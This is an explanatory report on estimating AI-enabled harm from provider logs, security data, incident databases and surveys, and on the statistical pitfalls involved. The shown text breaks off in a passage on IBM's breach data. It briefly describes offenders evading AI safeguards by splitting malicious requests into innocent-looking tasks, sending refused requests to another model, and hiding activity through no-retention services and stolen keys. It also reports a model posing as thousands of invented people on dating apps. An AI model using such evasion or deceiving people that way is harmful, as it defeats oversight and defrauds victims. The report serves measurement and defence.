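# Estimating how much harm AI enables from company logs, victim-side data, incident reports and surveys

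## What is being estimated, and who sees which part of it

AI-enabled harm is injury, loss or abuse that involved the use of an AI system. Scammers use AI to write messages and clone voices, abusers use it to make sexual images of real people, and hackers use it to write malicious code. It also includes harm to users themselves, as when a chatbot encourages a user's suicidal thoughts. Estimating how much of this happens is like estimating illegal drug use or unreported crime. Most cases leave no record that mentions AI, and the organisations that hold records keep them for their own purposes. AI companies log how customers use their models, security firms record attacks on the networks they defend, police take complaints, journalists report striking cases, and survey researchers question the public.

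None of them follows a case from start to finish. Maras writes in *AI crime*, an overview for the United Nations' crime research institute, that "we don't really know" how pervasive AI crime is. There is no standardised data collection worldwide and there are no agreed categories, so what researchers know comes from criminal cases, government press releases and the news. Data on ordinary cybercrime are hardly better. The National Academies' *Cybercrime Classification and Measurement* (2025), the report of a US expert panel, cites a government audit that found at least 13 federal agencies with a stake in collecting such data. The agencies had no common definition of cybercrime, and no single body combined their data.

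### The stages and who observes them

A case can pass through six stages, and some cases drop out at each one. Someone sends a request to a model; the model returns an output; someone uses that output against a target; the target is harmed, for example by losing money; the victim recognises that AI played a part; and the victim or someone else reports the case.

The company that runs a model, the provider, holds the logs of requests and outputs. Its staff can read a request for a fake bank letter, but they rarely learn whether anyone sent the letter or who paid. They have no logs for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on private hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by over 100 experts, points out that attackers can use these models entirely offline.

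Security firms first see AI misuse when somebody uses the output in an attack. Their telemetry, the data that email filters, network sensors and decoy servers record automatically, shows attacks arriving but seldom shows which tool wrote the message. Many of the recorded attacks harm nobody because the filter blocked them.

Victims are in a position to see the harm, but they don't always notice it. The National Academies panel notes that people whose details leak in a data breach may never know unless someone notifies them. Victims may also misjudge whether AI was involved. A grandparent may mistake a cloned voice for the real grandchild, or may think a human impersonator's voice was cloned.

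Police and hotlines hear only from victims who complain to them. Someone whose card number is stolen calls the card issuer, a company fears for its reputation, and both may doubt that the police can do anything. Local police refer some victims who do try to report to consumer organisations, which may send them back to the police. Journalists pick up even fewer cases. *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (2026), a study of Britain's mandatory reporting rules for cyber incidents, cites an estimate that only about 3% of cyber incidents become public, with revenue, industry and type of incident all affecting which ones do.

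Survey researchers question a sample of the whole population, so they reach victims who told no one, but they still depend on what respondents noticed and remember.

Harm has to pass through the most steps to appear in public databases of AI incidents, which editors or software compile mostly from news articles. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes these steps as six filters. The harm has to be detectable; someone has to recognise it as an AI failure; a record has to exist and survive; the record has to reach someone who reports it; the database has to pick up the report; and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. The losses multiply, so if half the cases got through each filter, fewer than 2% would get through all six.

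### Prevalence, exposure and the chance of being counted

Prevalence is the share of a stated population affected in a stated period. The population can be people or something else, such as views of content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest measures the share of a day's views that went to content breaking its rules. An item seen by a million users therefore counts a million times as much as an item seen by one. Pinterest samples views instead of relying on user reports because many users never report, those who went looking for the forbidden content don't want to, and rare kinds of violation produce too few reports to analyse. Across its policies, prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

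Exposure is the number of opportunities for the harm to occur, and it is the denominator of a rate. Mengesha and colleagues illustrate it with self-driving cars, where the data are unusually good. The US road safety agency recorded 537 incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, mostly property damage. The researchers estimate that the cars' yearly mileage rose from about 57 million miles to about 187 million over the same period. Incidents therefore nearly doubled while the rate fell from about 9.4 per million miles to about 5.4. The 2025 mileage is an extrapolation, but the rate still fell if the true figure was above about 108 million.

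Deliberate harm has no equivalent of a mileage figure, because attackers don't disclose their attempts and most failed attempts go unreported. When Mengesha and colleagues tried the same exercise on deepfake investment scams and on AI-enabled attacks against large financial firms, they declined to say whether harm per attempt was rising or falling.

A raw count therefore mixes three quantities: how much exposure there was, how often exposure led to harm, and how often somebody recorded the harm. The last of these is the capture probability, the chance that a given case appears in a given source. A low capture probability does little damage if it is the same for every case, because the source then holds a small but representative sample. Selection bias arises when the recorded cases differ from the missed ones, and in news-based databases the differences are large. Mengesha and colleagues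 say such a database is likely to include an American chatbot that produces a shocking output and goes viral, but unlikely to include a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language.

The probability that a source captures an incident also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, warns that incident databases gain more entries when public attention to AI rises, and that the number of accounts a company bans partly reflects how much it spends on detection. Counts can also depend heavily on a single contributor. In *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, one independent research site supplies more records than any other source. The registry declines to estimate prevalence from any of its counts.

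### An invented example

The following figures are invented. Suppose that in one year scammers make 100,000 attempts with the help of AI, 40,000 on one provider's model and the rest elsewhere. The provider flags 2,000 (5%) of the attempts on its model. Of all 100,000 attempts, 3% succeed, leaving 3,000 victims. Of the victims, 900 (30%) recognise the AI, and 63 of those (7%) complain to the federal police. Three cases reach the press.

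| Who could count | What the count covers | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Attempts flagged on its own model | 2,000 |
| Nobody | People who lost money | 3,000 |
| A survey of every adult | Victims who recognise the AI | 900 |
| Federal police | Complaints that mention AI | 63 |
| Press | Published cases | 3 |

Each count is correct, but none of them is the total. The provider's 2,000 is close to the 3,000 victims only by coincidence. It covers 2% of attempts, and if flagged attempts succeed as often as the others, only about 60 of them cost anyone money. A survey that reached every adult and got only honest answers would still miss the 2,100 victims who don't know of any AI scam against them. The police have 63 cases, or 2.1% of the victims. An analyst who knew the 30% and the 7% could multiply by about 48 to recover the total, but in practice nobody has those two figures.

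The counts can also change when the harm does not. Suppose there are as many attempts the next year and again 3,000 victims, but after a publicity campaign 60% of victims recognise the AI. Complaints double to 126. If scammers also move half of their work on the provider's model to open-weight models, the provider's count halves to 1,000. The rise in complaints would look like a surge in scams, and the fall in the provider's count would look like a success for safety measures.

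### AI-involved and AI-caused harm

All 3,000 losses in the example are AI-involved harm, meaning that someone used AI at some stage, whether or not it made a difference. AI-caused harm is the part that would not have happened without AI. No source in the table counts it, because that would require a comparison with a world in which the scammers had no AI.

Suppose that without AI 2% of attempts would have succeeded instead of 3%. If the scammers would still have made 100,000 attempts, they would have robbed 2,000 people anyway, and AI caused 1,000 of the 3,000 losses. But AI also saves labour. If the scammers could have made only 50,000 attempts without it, they would have robbed 1,000 people, and AI caused 2,000 of the losses. The logs, complaints and surveys would be the same in both cases.

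Uplift is the change that access to AI makes in the number, success or severity of harmful acts. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose experiments that measure uplift in a person's capability by dividing the performance of people with AI by the performance of people without it. The people without AI keep their search engines and other ordinary tools, so the ratio measures what the model adds to those. A ratio of 1 means no uplift. If people cannot do the task at all without AI, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has made a new kind of offender possible. In the scam example, the ratio for success per attempt is 1.5 whether AI caused 1,000 losses or 2,000, so an experiment on individual skill cannot determine the total number of losses without an estimate of how many more attempts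 people make.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that leading organisations define "uplift" in contradictory ways, so readers comparing studies should check which meaning each one uses. The research institute RAND uses it for any increase in human performance from access to AI, while Britain's AI Safety Institute uses it for help given to bad actors with harmful real-world tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and when it does, it means the improvement of one model version over another.

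Field data rarely show whether AI caused a harm or was only involved in it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that AI is contributing to faster and larger cyberattacks but says its effect on how often they occur is unknown. A rise in recorded attacks could come from AI assistance, better detection or something unrelated.

### Disagreements that are only about units

Sources also count different things. Providers count accounts or conversations, security firms count messages, databases count incidents, surveys count people, and police add up dollars as well as complaints. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, reports banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, while its study of malicious cyber activity covers 832 banned accounts over a year. The 11.4 million includes bans for violating any of the company's terms, including its rules on which countries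 it serves. Anthropic chose the 832 accounts because it had enough detail to classify their techniques, so neither figure is a count of hackers.

Some harms have no natural unit to count. The National Academies panel gives the example of a hospital hit by ransomware, software that locks a victim's computers until someone pays. An analyst might count the one machine where the attack began, all the locked machines, the staff who could not use them, or the patients who missed treatment. *The Agent Incident Registry* gives a coordinated campaign a single record, however many victims it had.

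The choice of category matters as much as the choice of unit. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026), which draws on five public sources about synthetic media, uses only the FBI complaint figures for cases flagged as involving such media. It leaves out the far broader totals for business email fraud and confidence fraud, which included those cases in earlier FBI reports. Using the broad totals from the same FBI data would make the problem look much bigger. The paper still does not claim that its five sources together give an unbiased estimate.

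### Correcting for imperfect detection

Suppose the unit is settled and an analyst has a fair sample. Someone or something still has to decide which items are cases, and the decisions contain errors. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. The flagged share of a sample is then the sum of true cases caught and non-cases flagged by mistake:

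observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen, two epidemiologists, published in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978):

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The top of the fraction subtracts the false alarms, and the bottom scales up the result to account for missed cases. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from East Africa, where 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. In a separate validation study, the test had a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%. The corrected figure is (0.053 + 0.969 − 1) / (0.941 + 0.969 − 1), or 2.4%, less than half the share who tested positive.

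The test went so far wrong, despite its accuracy, because HIV was uncommon in the group. When the thing sought is rare, nearly everything examined is a non-case, so a small error rate among the many non-cases can produce more flags than a high detection rate among the few cases. If 1,000 of a million views on Pinterest are of content that breaks a rule, a false alarm rate of 0.1% produces 999 false flags. Even if the labelling catches every violation, about half of its flags are wrong, and measured prevalence is about double the true figure. Missed cases distort the estimate far less, since a labeller that misses a tenth of the violations lowers it by only a tenth.

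Classifier errors distort an estimate far less when the thing being counted is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a security study of add-on packages for AI agents, used a classifier with 82.5% sensitivity and 94.2% specificity and found vulnerabilities in 26.1% of packages. Correcting for the classifier's errors moved the figure only to 26.5%, because missed cases and false alarms almost cancelled out. If only 1% of packages had been vulnerable, the same classifier would have flagged about 6.6%.

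AI-enabled harm is usually rare, and for rare things the correction is only as good as the estimate of specificity. If the invented provider's 40,000 scam attempts sit among 100 million conversations, a detector that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000 adds about 10,000 false alarms to the 2,000 correct flags. An analyst who knows that rate exactly can subtract the false alarms, divide the remainder by the 5% sensitivity and arrive at 40,000. An analyst who believes the false alarm rate is 0.008% instead of 0.01% will arrive at about 80,000, and one who believes it is 0.012% will arrive at zero. Even checking 100,000 harmless conversations would not reliably tell these rates apart, because a reviewer would expect to find ten false alarms at the true rate and could easily find seven or thirteen by luck.

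The HIV example has the same weakness. Its specificity was estimated from 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. The corrected 2.4% has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with almost no infection. Edwards and colleagues add that error rates from a validation study have to hold for the population under study. If they do not, the formula can give impossible answers, below zero or above 100%. The formula also fails when a test flags cases and non-cases equally often, because the results then carry no information about the true share. To avoid relying on error rates from a different population, Pinterest checks its labels on subsamples from the same daily draw. It applies the correction once the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

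The formula corrects errors only for items that somebody examined. In the HIV survey, 19 of the 244 women refused the test, so Edwards and colleagues had to account for them separately by giving more weight to tested women who resembled them. They could do this because the survey had recorded the refusers' age, education and habits. The invented provider has no comparable information about the 60,000 attempts that scammers ran on other models.

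## What AI companies see in their own usage logs

A provider's logs are too large for people to read, so software sorts them first. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes classifiers that run alongside ordinary conversations, each designed to detect one type of violation. These classifiers are versions of Claude instructed or trained for the job. A separate system compares uploaded images with digital fingerprints of known child abuse material, and users can also report content.

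Human investigators look into some of what the software flags and also follow leads from outside. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an inquiry, based on a lead from WhatsApp staff, into a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for romance, investment and gambling scams. The AI company then bans the accounts it finds breaking its rules and writes up a few of them as case studies. It could publish a count at any of these steps, and the counts would differ enormously.

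### Counts of banned accounts

Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, 1.45 million in the second half, and 11.4 million in early 2026, nearly eight times the previous figure. Part of the growth may come from a change in how Anthropic defined the bans. In August 2025, it described them as penalties for breaking its Usage Policy, the rules on what people may do with Claude. By January 2026, its description also included breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on which countries it serves.

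A smaller series suggests how much a new detector can change a count. Anthropic sent 613 pieces of content to the US clearing house for child abuse reports in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second half, an eightfold rise. In the first half it described only matching uploads against known material, but by the second half it was also using classifiers, which can detect images that nobody has catalogued. The rise could be due to users uploading more such material or to the classifiers finding more of what was there.

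Appeals are a weak check on wrongful bans. In the second half of 2025, users filed about 52,000 appeals and Anthropic reversed about 1,700 bans, which is 3% of the appeals and 0.1% of the bans. Neither percentage is an error rate, because a wrongly banned user may move to a competitor instead of appealing, and the owner of a thousand fake accounts has little reason to appeal.

Counting accounts can overstate the number of people involved. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes one operator in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake political news. The Chinese AI company Moonshot sent requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Counting accounts can also understate the number of people, since one account turned out to be a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

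OpenAI counts networks instead. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives a total of over 40 disrupted and reported since February 2024, which includes only the networks the company chose to write about. Its threat report for June 2026, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), describes two clusters of accounts and gives no total for bans.

### Anthropic's study of 832 accounts

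*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) looks much more closely at a small group of bans: 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarized what each user had done, extracted the techniques described in the summary, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. This gave 13,873 observed actions, or about 17 per account.

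Most of the activity was preparation. The users of 560 accounts (67.3%) had Claude help them develop malware or similar tools, and nearly as many wanted help disguising malicious files. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) were used for lateral movement, which means spreading from one compromised machine to others in the same network.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of ratings for how threatening the user is, how much the model contributed, and how much damage followed or could have followed. Because it is a sum, an account can score well above zero without any known victim, for instance when somebody has built working malware but there is no sign of its use. They write that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second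 six months.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), the US telecoms company's annual survey of security breaches, includes another breakdown of the same data. According to Munera's commentary, *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), it covers 793 offenders from March 2025 to February 2026, fewer than 1% of whom were rated high or critical. The median offender sought help with 15 techniques, and a few with 40 or 50. Verizon's analysts checked how many known malware programs already used each technique. Across 9,897 observations, the median was 55 programs. Under 2.5% of the malware-related observations involved techniques with one known example or none.

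Verizon concludes that AI's main impact is "currently operational" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2026), meaning that attackers use it to do familiar things faster and at larger scale. The data support this for catalogued techniques, but they could hardly have revealed a new way of organising an attack, because the analysts sorted everything into an existing catalogue. Guru and colleagues point out that the catalogue has no entry for an AI agent that runs an attack from one stage to the next by itself. The offender with the maximum score of 100 used such an agent in a spying campaign against governments and critical infrastructure. That offender used 30 techniques, about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk accounts.

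Verizon's version is based on accounts that Anthropic banned, so it doesn't independently confirm Anthropic's, even though Verizon's main breach statistics come from almost a hundred contributors. Adding the 793 to the 832 would count most of the same people twice.

### Why the percentages are not prevalence

Anthropic chose the 832 accounts because it had detailed information on them, so someone who asked for one piece of code and left would rarely be included, and anyone the classifiers missed could not be. The 67.3% is therefore a share of well-documented, detected offenders. It is not the share of hackers who use AI to write malware, or the share of Claude users who are hackers. The study doesn't give the number of users or attempts needed to calculate either share.

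The rise from 33.5% to 56.1% is harder to dismiss, but it has the same weakness. Guru and colleagues conclude from it that more people are using AI for cyber operations, although a share can rise while the number of people falls. They concede that improved detection may have contributed.

The ratio of riskier accounts to low-risk ones in the sample rose from about 0.50 to about 1.28. If the real mix of offenders stayed the same and detection alone caused the rise, a riskier account's chance of entering the sample, relative to a low-risk one's, must have grown by a factor of about two and a half. That is a big change for one year, but it is possible at a company that keeps rewriting its classifiers. A smaller improvement in detection combined with a real shift among offenders would give the same figures.

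Guru and colleagues cite changes in what users asked for as evidence of a real shift. Between the two halves, account discovery (finding out what user accounts exist in a network one has already entered) became 8.9% more common, and phishing became 8.6% less common. But these figures come from the same accounts, and a detector that had become better at detecting work inside networks would produce them too.

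The cut-off between low and medium also exaggerates the change. A third of accounts scored above it in one half of the year and more than half did in the other, so it must lie near the middle of the scores, where a modest general increase moves many accounts above it. Hardly any accounts were rated high or critical in Verizon's version, so nearly all the movement was probably from low to medium.

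Next year's figures will be even harder to compare with these, because Anthropic has used the study to update its classifiers to catch more of the highest-risk offenders. If those offenders make up a larger share of future bans, that would be the intended result of the update.

### What providers learn about outcomes

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers seven kinds of misuse: hacking, covert influence campaigns, surveillance, scams, biological research, conventional weapons, and "distillation", the unauthorised copying of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse", because it picked the most notable and novel ones. The report is therefore good evidence that these kinds of misuse happen, but it doesn't show how often. The number of cases in each category mostly reflects what the investigators found interesting.

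Anthropic's staff searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions the company regards as adversarial and found roughly 35 separate biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could have served harmful as well as useful purposes. This comes closer to a count because the search had a fixed period and a stated target, and it turned up harmless cases along with worrying ones. It doesn't measure how many such efforts use AI elsewhere.

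How much a provider learns about the consequences depends on what the model did. When users publish text elsewhere, the logs don't show what happens next. Anthropic writes of influence campaigns that "our visibility into these operations ends once it's live", and its investigators have to look for the material on social media. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 invented news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and most of those that Anthropic identified drew little reaction from real readers. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic reached listeners every day because it had a radio station. The amount of text in the logs would be a poor guide to which operation had more influence.

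In OpenAI's June 2026 cases, too, most of the posts it could trace got little or no visible response. For the Cambodian scam network, OpenAI infers from the scammers' messages that they may have contacted hundreds of targets. Some messages mention individuals losing thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify those claims and does not know the total losses.

Usage logs record more of the harm when the model carries out the harmful act itself. Anthropic could report that a French-speaking hacker targeted 42 organisations and got inside at least 14, because the hacker's AI agents were working through Claude. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as human users, playing over 4,700 invented people who exchanged messages with at least 25,000 real people during two weeks in April 2026. Counts of organisations breached and people deceived are much closer to measuring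 harm than counts of bans, but Anthropic gives no figure for what the dating-app users lost. As more offenders hand whole operations to AI agents, providers should be able to observe more of the later stages, though only on the models they run.

### A figure with a denominator

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.15% of users active in a given week, or one in about 670, have conversations that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate specifies a population, a period and a definition, so it measures prevalence, which ban counts cannot do.

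The figure's population, period and definition each limit how it can be used. The population is ChatGPT's users, who are not a sample of the public. The period is a week, and a weekly share does not by itself give a yearly one. The yearly share would be 0.15% if the same people showed the signs every week, and 7.8% if different people did so each week and everyone used ChatGPT all year. The definition covers only explicit signs. OpenAI's companion figure, 0.05% of messages, also includes implicit ones, so the two figures differ in what they count as well as in their units.

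The estimate also counts users in distress without showing that ChatGPT harmed them, and most may have been in distress before they opened it. The share of these conversations in which the model responded badly would be closer to a measure of harm. OpenAI estimates that an update cut the rate of unsatisfactory responses by 65%, but it does not publish the rate. Its tests scored the new model's responses as 91% compliant with the company's standards, but the test conversations were chosen to be difficult, and OpenAI cautions that error rates on them do not represent ordinary traffic. Multiplying 0.15% by the remaining 9% would therefore not give the share of users who received a bad response.

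### How classifier errors affect the 0.15%

OpenAI acknowledges that when conversations are this rare, small differences in measurement can change the result a great deal. For example, if 1,500 of a million weekly users (0.15%) really show the signs, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would find 1,350 of them. It would also wrongly flag 0.1% of the other 998,500 users, or about 999 people. In total it would flag 0.235% of users, and about 43% of those flags would be false.

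The table below varies the specificity and keeps the sensitivity at 90%.

| Specificity | False flags per million users | Share of users flagged | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9,985 | 1.13% | 88% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 0.235% | 43% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 0.145% | 7% |

OpenAI's post does not give the sensitivity or specificity of its detection, or indicate whether the 0.15% already accounts for false positives. If that figure were the raw output of the classifier in the middle row, the Rogan-Gladen correction would reduce it to about 0.056%, just over a third of the published figure. A classifier with a specificity of 99.85% would flag 0.15% of users even if none were suicidal. OpenAI's estimate is not necessarily too high, because the company could have removed most false positives by checking flags by hand. The estimate could even be too low if the classifier flags only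 clear cases and misses enough real ones. An outsider cannot tell which happened.

Counting users by their flagged messages can also inflate the estimate. Suppose a classifier reads each message separately and wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless messages. If the errors are independent and one flag is enough to count a user, it will wrongly count about 0.5% of people who send 50 harmless messages in a week, over three times the share OpenAI reports. Heavy users would look more troubled than light users just because they send more messages.

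A provider can estimate fairly easily how many of its flags are false by having staff read a sample of flagged conversations. Finding the missed cases takes far more work. In the example, the classifier missed 150 of the nearly one million people it did not flag, or about one in 6,650, so reviewers would have to check about 66,500 unflagged users to expect to find ten missed cases. They can shorten the search by focusing on conversations that scored just below the classifier's threshold, but they will then overlook people whose language the classifier doesn't recognise at all.

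Human review is an imperfect check too. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge whether a model's responses to distressed users were acceptable, they agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. This suggests that experts reading the same conversation will sometimes reach different conclusions, but it doesn't give an error rate for the 0.15% figure, because the clinicians were judging the model's responses and not the users' state of mind.

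### Misuse that leaves no usable record

Much misuse never appears in a given provider's logs because offenders use several models. The dating-app studio used Claude to hold the conversations, one rival model to suggest replies for its paid human staff, and another to make the profile pictures. In a case involving virus research, the developers of a resale platform wrote software that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

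Company logs also don't cover privately run models. Anthropic banned a consultant in Mali who had used Claude to design a phone surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The finished system runs on local models, so the ban did not stop it. Anthropic's logs record how the consultant built it but not whom the service has watched with it.

Some misuse passes through the provider's systems but looks harmless. The dating-app studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation revealed that users were paying to talk to people who did not exist. An Iranian developer of spying tools split the work into small programming tasks that each looked innocent. Claude refused nine out of ten of his openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently on the small tasks.

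In other cases the logs are missing or list the wrong customer. Some business customers have agreements that the provider will keep no copy of their conversations, and the platform for virus researchers used such a service to hide what its users were asking. Hackers also steal legitimate customers' access keys. One of them used only stolen keys for a month, so his requests appeared in the logs as the owners' activity.

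Providers fill some of these gaps by sharing information. Anthropic passed details of the dating-app operation to the other companies whose models the studio was using, and OpenAI sent what it learned about the Cambodian network to industry partners and the authorities. Such tips help companies stop offenders, but they complicate counting, because a case that one company passes to another can appear in both companies' totals even though they didn't find it independently.

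Outsiders usually can't tell when two companies have reported the same offender. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders may use different AI models at different points in their work, but Anthropic labels offenders with internal codes and OpenAI gives its clusters its own names. In their 2026 reports, both companies describe Chinese operations directed at the same dissident, known online as Teacher Li. The operators in Anthropic's report monitored his account, and those in OpenAI's asked for insults to post about him. The published details don't show whether these were two groups or one group using both companies' models.

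## What security firms and defenders record

Security firms' records seldom show which tools an attacker used, so someone has to infer whether AI was involved. The published figures depend heavily on who makes that inference and how.

### Emails that look machine-written

*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) examined hundreds of thousands of unwanted and malicious emails that the security company Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. Nobody can be certain whether a person or an AI wrote a given email, but the researchers assumed that people had written practically all of those sent before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The share of these older emails that a detector attributes to AI is therefore its false alarm rate. The researchers also had language models write a varied set of emails to check how well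 the detectors recognised AI text.

All three detectors showed a steady rise in AI-written email after ChatGPT's release. The estimate from the most precise one is that by April 2025 AI wrote at least 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise, a kind of fraud in which the attacker typically writes to a senior employee, such as the finance chief, and asks for a money transfer.

The baseline is the study's great strength because it comes from the same stream of mail as the emails being tested. But it is old, and human writing may have changed since 2022 as people pick up phrases from AI text and scammers copy each other's templates. If the false alarm rate has risen unnoticed by five percentage points, the true share for spam would be about 48%, close to the published figure, but the share for business email compromise would fall from 14% to about 9.5%. The detectors may also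 miss real attackers' AI text if it differs from the samples the researchers made, which would make both figures too low.

Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), the company's summary of the study, reports that the AI emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than the human ones, but were no more urgent in tone. The researchers conclude that attackers mostly use AI to polish their English. If a scammer drafts a message and has a chatbot correct it, the fraud counts as AI-involved, but the scammer might well have sent the uncorrected draft. Some of the spam also seemed to consist of reworded versions of the same message. One spammer who generates a thousand variants adds a thousand emails to the count, so the 51% figure for AI-generated spam doesn't mean that 51% of spammers use AI.

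The filter also affects the result, because the study could use only mail that Barracuda had detected. In TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, Hao explains that attackers currently use AI mainly to get past spam filters and to reduce errors. If this works, the sample underrepresents AI-written mail. For example, if filters catch 95% of human-written spam and 80% of AI-written spam, and AI wrote 51% of the caught spam, then AI wrote 55% of all spam and 83% of the spam that gets through. The study doesn't cover the spam that gets through, which is the only spam people can fall for.

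Barracuda's claim that AI probably wrote most of the mail in the average junk folder goes beyond its sample, in which most recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken. TechRadar's *Major spam email warning* goes further in its headline, which says AI now generates "almost all of your junk mail", though the article itself gives the correct figure of 51%.

Some vendors report far higher figures. *SoK* (2025), an academic analysis of AI-written phishing, repeats a claim by the security company KnowBe4 that 82% of phishing emails incorporate language models. Phishing is a narrower category than spam, and "incorporate" could cover more than writing the text, so the 82% figure for phishing and the 51% figure for spam don't necessarily conflict. To compare them, an analyst would need KnowBe4's definition and its detector's false alarm rate.

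*Send to which account?* (2025), a study of software that keeps scammers talking, cites a 2023 report by the security firm SlashNext that malicious phishing emails rose 1,265%. The press linked the rise to ChatGPT, but the figure as cited counts phishing emails whether or not AI was used to write them, so it doesn't measure AI use.

The opposite mistake is to treat all AI-written email as an attack. Mimecast, which also sells email security, ran a detector on a sample of emails and found that AI writing was increasing. It notes that the detector did not check whether messages were malicious. The increase therefore includes replies that office workers had a chatbot draft.

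### Breach investigations and the misread 31%

A breach investigation begins after an organisation has lost control of its data. Verizon's 2026 report covers more than 31,000 security incidents between November 2024 and October 2025. More than 22,000 of them were confirmed breaches, in which data reached someone unauthorised. The victims were in 145 countries.

The main finding of Verizon's report is that exploiting software flaws has become the most common way in. Intruders started this way in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. The 31% is a share of about 20,000 breaches, which exclude those caused by mistakes or by insiders abusing their access. Stolen passwords, previously the most common way in, fell from 22% to 13%. The figure would have been 16% if Verizon had not added a category for "pretexting", in which the attacker holds a conversation with the victim under a false identity.

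None of these percentages refers to AI, but a reader of Verizon's May 19 press release could easily think the 31% figure does. *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) states that 31% of breaches start with "vulnerability exploitation in an AI world" and that attackers use AI to exploit known flaws within hours instead of months.

Several publications wrongly tied the exploited flaws to AI. CGTN's *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, report says* (2026), based on a Reuters story, called them "AI-detected vulnerabilities". Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* carried the headline "AI Helped Hackers Exploit Vulnerabilities in 31% of Recent Breaches". *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), a bulletin from ThaiCERT, the Thai government's national computer emergency team, repeated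 the error within three days of the DBIR's release.

The confusion is easier to make because the full report also found that 32% of the break-in methods for which Anthropic's banned users sought help involved exploiting software flaws. That figure is close to the 31% only by chance, since it is a share of the methods that detected offenders asked an AI about, while the 31% is a share of breaches.

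AI may still have contributed to the rise from 20% to 31%, but Verizon's data suggest other possible explanations. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those known to be under attack, down from 38% the year before. The median organisation had 16 such flaws to fix, up from 11, and the median time to fix one completely rose from 32 to 43 days. Old flaws also remained useful to attackers, as 80% of the listed flaws they exploited almost every day dated from before 2024. AI could have made a difference in a large share of the 31% or in almost none of it.

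Verizon's analysts wonder whether a victim organisation would notice an attacker's use of AI, so they turned to Anthropic's data on banned accounts. In that data, phishing made up 44% of the methods of breaking in, yet phishing's share of actual breaches stayed at 16%. The analysts suggest that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the share would also stay the same if phishing breaches and all other breaches grew at the same pace. It also doesn't cover fraud against private individuals, whom Verizon excludes unless an organisation was also compromised.

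The sample has its own selection bias. Ransomware was involved in 48% of breaches, but in an appendix, the risk analyst Tony Martin-Vegue warns readers not to treat this figure as an organisation's chance of being hit. It describes organisations that suffered a breach, noticed it, and reported it or had someone else report it. Verizon gives a margin of error of at most 0.9 percentage points for the full set of breaches, but this covers only random sampling error, not changes in who contributes data or Verizon's decision to collect more from large public extortion campaigns. When one such campaign uses the same flaw against hundreds of companies, it adds hundreds of breaches in which the attackers got in the same way.

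### What breached companies told IBM

IBM (2026) does publish a share of breaches that involved AI. Its annual cost study, conducted by the Ponemon Institute, covers 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. One in four malicious breaches was "AI-enabled", a 56% increase over the previous year. Some of the 602 organisations had accidental breaches, so the finding is based on at most about 150 AI-enabled cases.

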